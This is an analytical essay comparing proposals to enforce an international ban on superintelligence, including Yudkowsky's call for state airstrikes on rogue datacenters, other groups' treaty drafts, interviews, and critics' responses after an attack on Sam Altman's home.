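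Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that enforcement is unnecessary among governments that share their view of the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about states that understand it. The two pairs disagree about how many governments will. Katzke and Futerman assume informed and rational leaders because the advocates of a race do too. That assumption is fair in an argument with those advocates, but it is a poor basis for judging whether a treaty can do without penalties. Their model also has only two players. With nine or ten capable states, a single leader with a high *B* would be enough to make enforcement necessary.

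They also rely on force. States comply because they fear that a rival would attack a secret project, which is an unwritten threat of force. Yudkowsky wrote the threat down because he thought a government that has to guess may guess wrong.

Katzke and Futerman's advice on what to control is more useful. Drawing on earlier research into arms control, they argue that inspection works best when states can easily tell the forbidden activity from civilian work, and when inspectors can find it without going through military secrets. They think a superintelligence project meets these conditions but AI in general does not, so a treaty should cover only the largest general-purpose projects. States could keep the computers that run military AI in different buildings from the ones that train the largest models. A limit of sixteen H100s conflicts with this advice because it would cover university laboratories.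 Katzke and Futerman accept, however, that better algorithms would make a narrow treaty harder to maintain.

### What a missing clause can show

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and strong public support. The organisers wanted as many signatures as possible, and people can sign it whether or not they support using force, so the lack of an enforcement clause is no evidence of what the signatories think about enforcement. *The Compendium* also leaves out force, but this is little evidence of its writers' views, because Connor Leahy, Miotti and others published it in 2024 to explain the risk of extinction to general readers.

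Miotti's treaty text is detailed enough to include articles on working languages and on the city where the parties would meet, but it has none on what happens to a government that breaks its promise. He may have thought that the threat of force would deter states from signing, that the Security Council would deal with violations, or that the future agency should decide. In any case, a state reading the text could not tell what would happen to a violator. By leaving this open, Miotti took a weaker position than if he had rejected force.

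MIRI went further than any advocate of a ban in the table, since both the If Anyone Builds It website and MIRI's summary of the November agreement name military force. None of the authors in the table wrote a plan that discusses strikes on a country outside the agreement and rules them out.

| Plan | Who enforces | Against whom | By what means | Military action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Each party at home; an agency to follow | Developers; reports on suspects go to the Security Council | Emergency shutdowns, declarations of chips, talks | Absent, though the Security Council could order it |
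| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 (summary) | National, then international institutions | Rogue states and other rogue developers | National laws, then an international oversight system | Absent |
| *The Compendium*, 2024 | Open | Open | An explanation of the danger, with no scheme of enforcement | Absent |
| Katzke and Futerman, 2024 | The rival powers | Each other | Inspection and fear of war | Implied |
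| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | Governments | Developers | Caps, liability, controls in chips | Not among its main measures |
| PauseAI's proposal | An agency like the IAEA | States and developers | Inspection and reporting | Outside the powers of such an agency |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | A network of safety institutes | Developers above a threshold | Audits and orders to pause | Not part of the network's authority |
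| ControlAI, direct plan | Countries, by agreement | Anyone developing superintelligence | National laws, then international rules | Left open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 (no halt) | Any rival state | A state making a bid for dominance | Espionage, sabotage, strikes | Named |
| *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* | An international body and individual states | Anyone above agreed limits | Control of chips, off-switches, intervention | Implied |
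| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Open | Open | A prohibition, without details | Absent because of its form |

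## What the authors said when questioned, and how critics heard them

Interviewers asked Yudkowsky and Soares about military force in 2024 and 2025, and neither man withdrew the threat of airstrikes. The only part of the 2023 article that Yudkowsky said he might reword was the part about nuclear war. He defended the airstrike sentence again in an essay in April 2026, three days after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

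### Answers to interviewers

In January 2024 the journalist Tom Lamont interviewed Yudkowsky for *Robot Wars*, a magazine feature about people who want to resist AI, and asked him about the TIME article (Lamont, 2024). Yudkowsky said he had written it in a rush and stood by all of it, except perhaps the part about nuclear weapons. "I would pick more careful phrasing now," he said. He therefore affirmed the airstrike and qualified only the phrasing of the nuclear passage. He may just have wanted to keep readers from thinking he was threatening nuclear strikes, a misreading he had already corrected on Twitter.

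Lamont's feature could also have led readers to confuse the state force Yudkowsky proposed with attacks by activists, which he had rejected the year before. It puts his proposal for airstrikes alongside the ideas of a student protester who had listed sabotage of AI computing infrastructure as a possible form of resistance. The magazine's introduction describes people who want to say no to AI "even if that means taking up arms".

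Soares gave a much longer answer in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 25 September 2025, nine days after the book came out. The host, Jon Bateman, had taken part in discussions of international rules for cyber operations, and said they very often got stuck on monitoring and enforcement. He told Soares that the book's proposal clearly allowed for countries to go to war over a datacenter, and asked what would happen if the opposing country was North Korea, India or Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons.

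Soares replied that nobody should ever have to go to war over this if governments get the diplomacy right. He wanted them to rely first on every country realising that superintelligence is against its own interest, and then on a monitored treaty with some means of shutting projects down. If both failed, he said, governments should try non-violent sabotage like the Stuxnet worm, and use force only as a last resort, to defend their own lives.

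This is milder than the book, in which the allies may go straight from a warning to an airstrike. Bateman pointed out that Stuxnet had only delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and that Israel and the United States had later attacked it militarily. Soares agreed, but still thought states should start with "the delaying actions".

Soares went further on nuclear war, however, than the book's scenario. He said nations should make clear that they consider the creation of a superintelligence worse than "nuclear fire", because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. He then said the danger ranks above nuclear war "or at least on par", and finally just on par. Yudkowsky had asked governments for such a public ranking in 2023, but the book's scenario left it out. Soares volunteered the ranking when Bateman asked about nuclear-armed countries. His shift from "above" to "on par" may mean little,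 since people speak loosely in interviews and Carnegie warns that its AI-generated transcript may contain errors. He never directly said what the attackers should do if the other country retaliated with nuclear weapons.

Soares had already raised enforcement himself when asked about China. He said preventing a rogue superintelligence anywhere on Earth is a national security issue "whether you have an international treaty or not". If he meant this literally, a frightened state would not need a coalition or a treaty to act.

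While publicising the book, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that every AI company should be shut down and "treated the same way by the law", even though he thought OpenAI's management was worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees were better. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes the remark. A government could shut down the companies in its own country with courts and police, without using bombers. The newspaper's profile of him, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), opens with his first meeting with its writer, when he put the chance that AI would kill the writer at 99.5 per cent, a level of certainty that gives him little reason to moderate his views on enforcement.

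These answers are fairly good evidence of what the two men will stand by, because each question gave them an easy chance to retreat. They are weaker evidence of how central force is to their thinking, since the interviewer raised it both times. Being blunt also does them less harm than it would do most campaigners. In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander observes that MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and may respond better to a clear one.

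### The essay of April 2026

According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026), the attack on Altman's home was at about 3.40 a.m. on 10 April. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect who had written online about human extinction through AI. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years, and a moderator had warned him about one of them. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he was not one of its activists. Police arrested two more people after a second incident near the house on 12 April, which OpenAI said was unconnected to Altman.

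Some critics blamed the campaign against superintelligence for the violence. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* accepted that the campaign's leaders sincerely condemned it, but asked how people who expect extinction could morally justify doing no more than writing articles and giving speeches. It argued that if a greater harm justifies a more extreme response, then at some point the failure of petitions would seem to justify violence.

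Yudkowsky answers this kind of charge in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published on 13 April. He starts with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky grants that law rests on force, but thinks most people rightly see a difference between a tax office and a bandit. In a well-run state, the violence comes from a short list of known sources, and people can avoid it by learning the rules and obeying them. He admits that laws can still be unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two-thirds of the harvest. He thinks a ban on superintelligence should rely on this predictable kind of force, and hopes governments would rarely have to use it.

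Yudkowsky rejects unlawful violence mainly because he thinks it could not work. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, the others would buy its share of NVIDIA's chips. No single researcher has the secret of superintelligence, and if the one about to make the next advance died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity; it would only mean that everyone died slightly later. He compares a desperate person who turns to violence to a parent who kills puppies because their child has cancer. Killing puppies won't cure the child, even if the parent is certain of the diagnosis.

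He adds that a movement that turns violent loses the sympathy of the public and politicians, and says that statistics show nonviolent movements succeed more often. A reader who had reviewed the research replied that violent protests probably do not work (80 per cent confidence) and peaceful ones probably do (90 per cent). Another reader objected that the published results may be biased, because researchers and journals have little interest in a paper showing that violence succeeds.

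Yudkowsky's argument that violence would be futile is a good answer to The Dossier, because a person who wants to prevent extinction has no reason to do something that would not prevent it. But the argument depends on facts about the AI industry. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a firmer position in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, writing that such violence would be immoral "even if it were effective". Yudkowsky emphasises futility because he wants to persuade people who might be desperate enough to set morality aside.

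His test also applies to states. He supports lawful force because it could stop AI development everywhere, but the essay offers no evidence on whether bombing a datacenter would do more than delay a determined government.

The standard of predictability creates a problem for MIRI's own draft treaty. Yudkowsky wants force to come from a few sources whose rules people can learn, but Article XII lets every party attack on its own judgment of the evidence and sets no minimum size for a datacenter to become a target. Yudkowsky's essay mentions the draft but does not discuss Article XII, summarizing the treaty as gathering the expensive AI chips in a limited number of internationally supervised datacenters. One reader of the essay objected more generally that governments that often make exceptions to their own rules are unpredictable too.

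He also explains why the ban should cover countries that never agreed to it. If a product endangers only willing customers, he would normally leave the decision to them and the seller. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, different cities and countries can try different laws. He thinks superintelligence calls for international treaties because it would kill people on the other side of the planet. When some people asked his opinion of a proposed national ban on new datacenters, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. His argument is a good reason for countries to care what their neighbours build, but it doesn't establish a legal right to bomb what they build.

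### What changed after the clarifications of 2023

Much of the essay repeats what Yudkowsky wrote soon after the TIME article, including his argument, citing Orwell and Heinlein, that there is a duty to be open about force.

| Subject | Article and posts of 2023 | Essay of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use force | States, never private persons | The same |
| Target | A cluster in a country outside the agreement | An unmonitored datacenter that defies the ban |
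| Example | Russia builds, against Britain, the United States and China | North Korea builds with stolen chips, against the United States and China |
| Step before the strike | None in the article | A demand to shut the datacenter down |
| Weapons | Conventional, with no first use of nuclear weapons | The same |
| Nuclear war | Preventing it ranks below preventing extinction by AI | Fear of retaliation must not protect the datacenter; no ranking of the two dangers |
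| Reason for announcing the threat | To avoid war by miscalculation | The same, and to show that states would really enforce the treaty |
| Prospects | He expected no government to agree, and everyone to die | The control of nuclear weapons shows that a ban is possible, though not easy |

The North Korean example is the most important addition. Yudkowsky says North Korea is believed to have around 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored datacenter, he says, diplomats should tell it that the site terrifies the United States and China, and that the two countries will destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If North Korea refused, they should carry out the threat. He doubts that it would respond with nuclear weapons, since that "wouldn't end well for them", but he does not think fear of such a response should let one country wreck a system that protects all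 life on Earth.

He applied the same rule to Russia in 2023, but the new example makes it much easier to accept. Suppose that retaliation is certain and that the strike really does remove the danger from AI. Suppose also that North Korea's reply would kill 10 million people, while a full nuclear exchange with Russia would kill half of the world's 8 billion. (These figures are an illustration, not Yudkowsky's.) Counting only people now alive, the strike is the lesser evil if the datacenter's chance of causing extinction is above

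10 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.1 per cent for North Korea, and 4 billion / 8 billion = 50 per cent for Russia.

A president who put the chance at 10 per cent would bomb the North Korean datacenter but not the Russian one. The essay does not limit the rule to countries with small arsenals, so a reader can agree with Yudkowsky about North Korea without accepting his policy.

Yudkowsky also gives examples of wars that began because a government misread a warning. He cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took polite British messages as conciliatory, and says that Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. Kuwait is the better example, because the American ambassador had told Saddam that her government took no position on his border dispute. In Poland's case, Britain had publicly promised five months before the invasion to defend the country.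 Hitler knew of the promise but doubted that Britain would keep it, and plainer language might not have changed his mind. A nuclear power would have the same doubt about a threat to bomb its datacenter.

### "Bombing datacenters"

Yudkowsky complains in the essay that people misquote him. Some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", a phrase he says he never used. In his 2023 TIME article, he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He says that TIME gave him only a day to write the article, but that he thought he had worded this part quite carefully. He argues it should have been clear that he meant a state defending a ban and not "some guy with a truck bomb". He also again denies that he ever proposed to "nuke" datacenters.

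He is right that the two words are not a quotation from the article. As a paraphrase, they describe the weapon accurately, because destroying a building by airstrike is bombing it. But they leave out who does the bombing and under what circumstances, so they could describe a crime as well as a government policy.

Some paraphrases of the proposal keep this context. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a profile of Yudkowsky, says that he has supported bombing datacenters if "rogue nations" threaten to build superhuman AI in violation of international agreements. This is close to his position, although a country that never joined an agreement cannot violate it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* is looser, reporting that "some have argued" for bombing a datacenter to keep a rogue superintelligence from getting "out of the box". Yudkowsky wants to destroy the datacenter before it produces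 a superintelligence, because he thinks afterwards would be too late. The article also jokes that Iran took the idea seriously when its Revolutionary Guard threatened to annihilate OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a threat that had nothing to do with enforcing a ban.

Yudkowsky's account of the 2023 sentence is not entirely faithful either. He now describes the strike as protecting "a previously successful ban" from disruption, but the article did not require the ban to have succeeded first. In the same passage, he asked governments to stop large training runs and to be willing to bomb a country outside the agreement. Under those terms, a newly formed coalition could have sent its bombers at once. The essay is good evidence of what Yudkowsky believed in 2026, but the article and the posts that followed it are better evidence of what he meant in 2023.

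### How reviewers read the enforcement proposals

UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) said that if a country broke the treaty, "its data centers should be bombed", and judged that this was not an overreaction if one accepts the premise. The reviewer noted that President Trump had bombed Iran's nuclear facilities to stop it making a bomb, and asked whether he should consider blowing up his friends' data centers too. The reviewer was less confident than the authors that AI means doom, but thought that even a 25 per cent chance of extinction was at least a thousand times too high.

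UnHerd's review made the proposal sound more ordinary than it is by comparing its "teeth" to those of nuclear non-proliferation treaties, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorise its members to bomb other countries. The review also describes a country that breaks the proposed treaty, whereas the country in the book's scenario never joined. It does not discuss the scenario's threat of nuclear retaliation, which is the hardest part of the proposal to accept.

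Other writers found the proposals extreme. DT Next's profile writer calls his own view of AI "considerably more moderate", gives his opposition to bombing datacenters as an example, and does not treat the book as milder than the 2023 article. Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls the book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress", so it objects to the ban itself, even if no government ever has to enforce it with bombs.

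In the interview with Bateman, Soares replied to this kind of criticism that the risk itself is extreme. If a bridge had a 25 per cent chance of collapsing, he said, nobody would keep it open for its benefits. He also argued that many AI researchers who put the danger that high believe a halt is impossible, rather than defending the gamble. The bridge analogy is a good argument for stopping dangerous work at home, but a much weaker one for airstrikes because, unlike closing a bridge, they risk a war.

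Many reviewers focused on the prediction rather than enforcement. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The three unsettled questions in Kraus's review are also about the danger. This focus is reasonable, since anyone who rejects the prediction has no need to consider the airstrikes. But it leaves out readers who accept a moderate risk and want to know how much force that risk would justify.

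The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the strategy as a whole. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that the book comes closer than he does to putting "all the eggs in one basket", because he would try many kinds of measures at once. The post argues that nobody can be more than 90 per cent confident that a race to superintelligence will go well, so the race carries at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book claims far more than that, and that he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10 per cent and thought a global moratorium was the only viable way to reduce it. His criticism matters for enforcement because a plan that relies entirely on a halt needs the halt to work in every country.

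*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a writer with a background in national security, criticizes the proposals as too weak. It compares the call for a treaty to warning that drug cartels are about to fight on your street and then asking the homeowners' association for a stern resolution. It also mentions the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war eleven years before the Second World War. When readers pressed for something equal to the claimed danger, the reviewer suggested a world government, or forcing everyone who knows how to build AI into a "tech-free monastery" and hunting down those who refused. The reviewer said that if this risked a nuclear war with China, governments would have to fight one, but doubted that either plan would work.

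The comparison with a homeowners' association on the cartels' street leaves out the force the book proposes, since the association has no bombers. As a reader replied, the book's minimum policy is that the great powers agree to use a "bunker-buster" on any datacenter they cannot monitor, which would take far less effort than creating a world government. Yudkowsky would also reject a deliberate nuclear war, given his view on first use.

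The reviewer's other precedent, the Baruch Plan, is harder to dismiss. In 1946 the United States proposed that a United Nations body control atomic energy worldwide, and offered to give up its own bombs eventually. The reviewer points out that the plan resembled the book's proposal and failed in much more favourable circumstances, and that the book never mentions it. The 2026 essay cites the later success of non-proliferation, on which Washington and Moscow cooperated despite their hostility. But five countries already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and Yudkowsky does not think the world can wait until five countries have a superintelligence.

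The Baruch Plan failed partly over enforcement. Bernard Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. The November agreement avoids that obstacle by letting the United States and China each block a ruling against itself.
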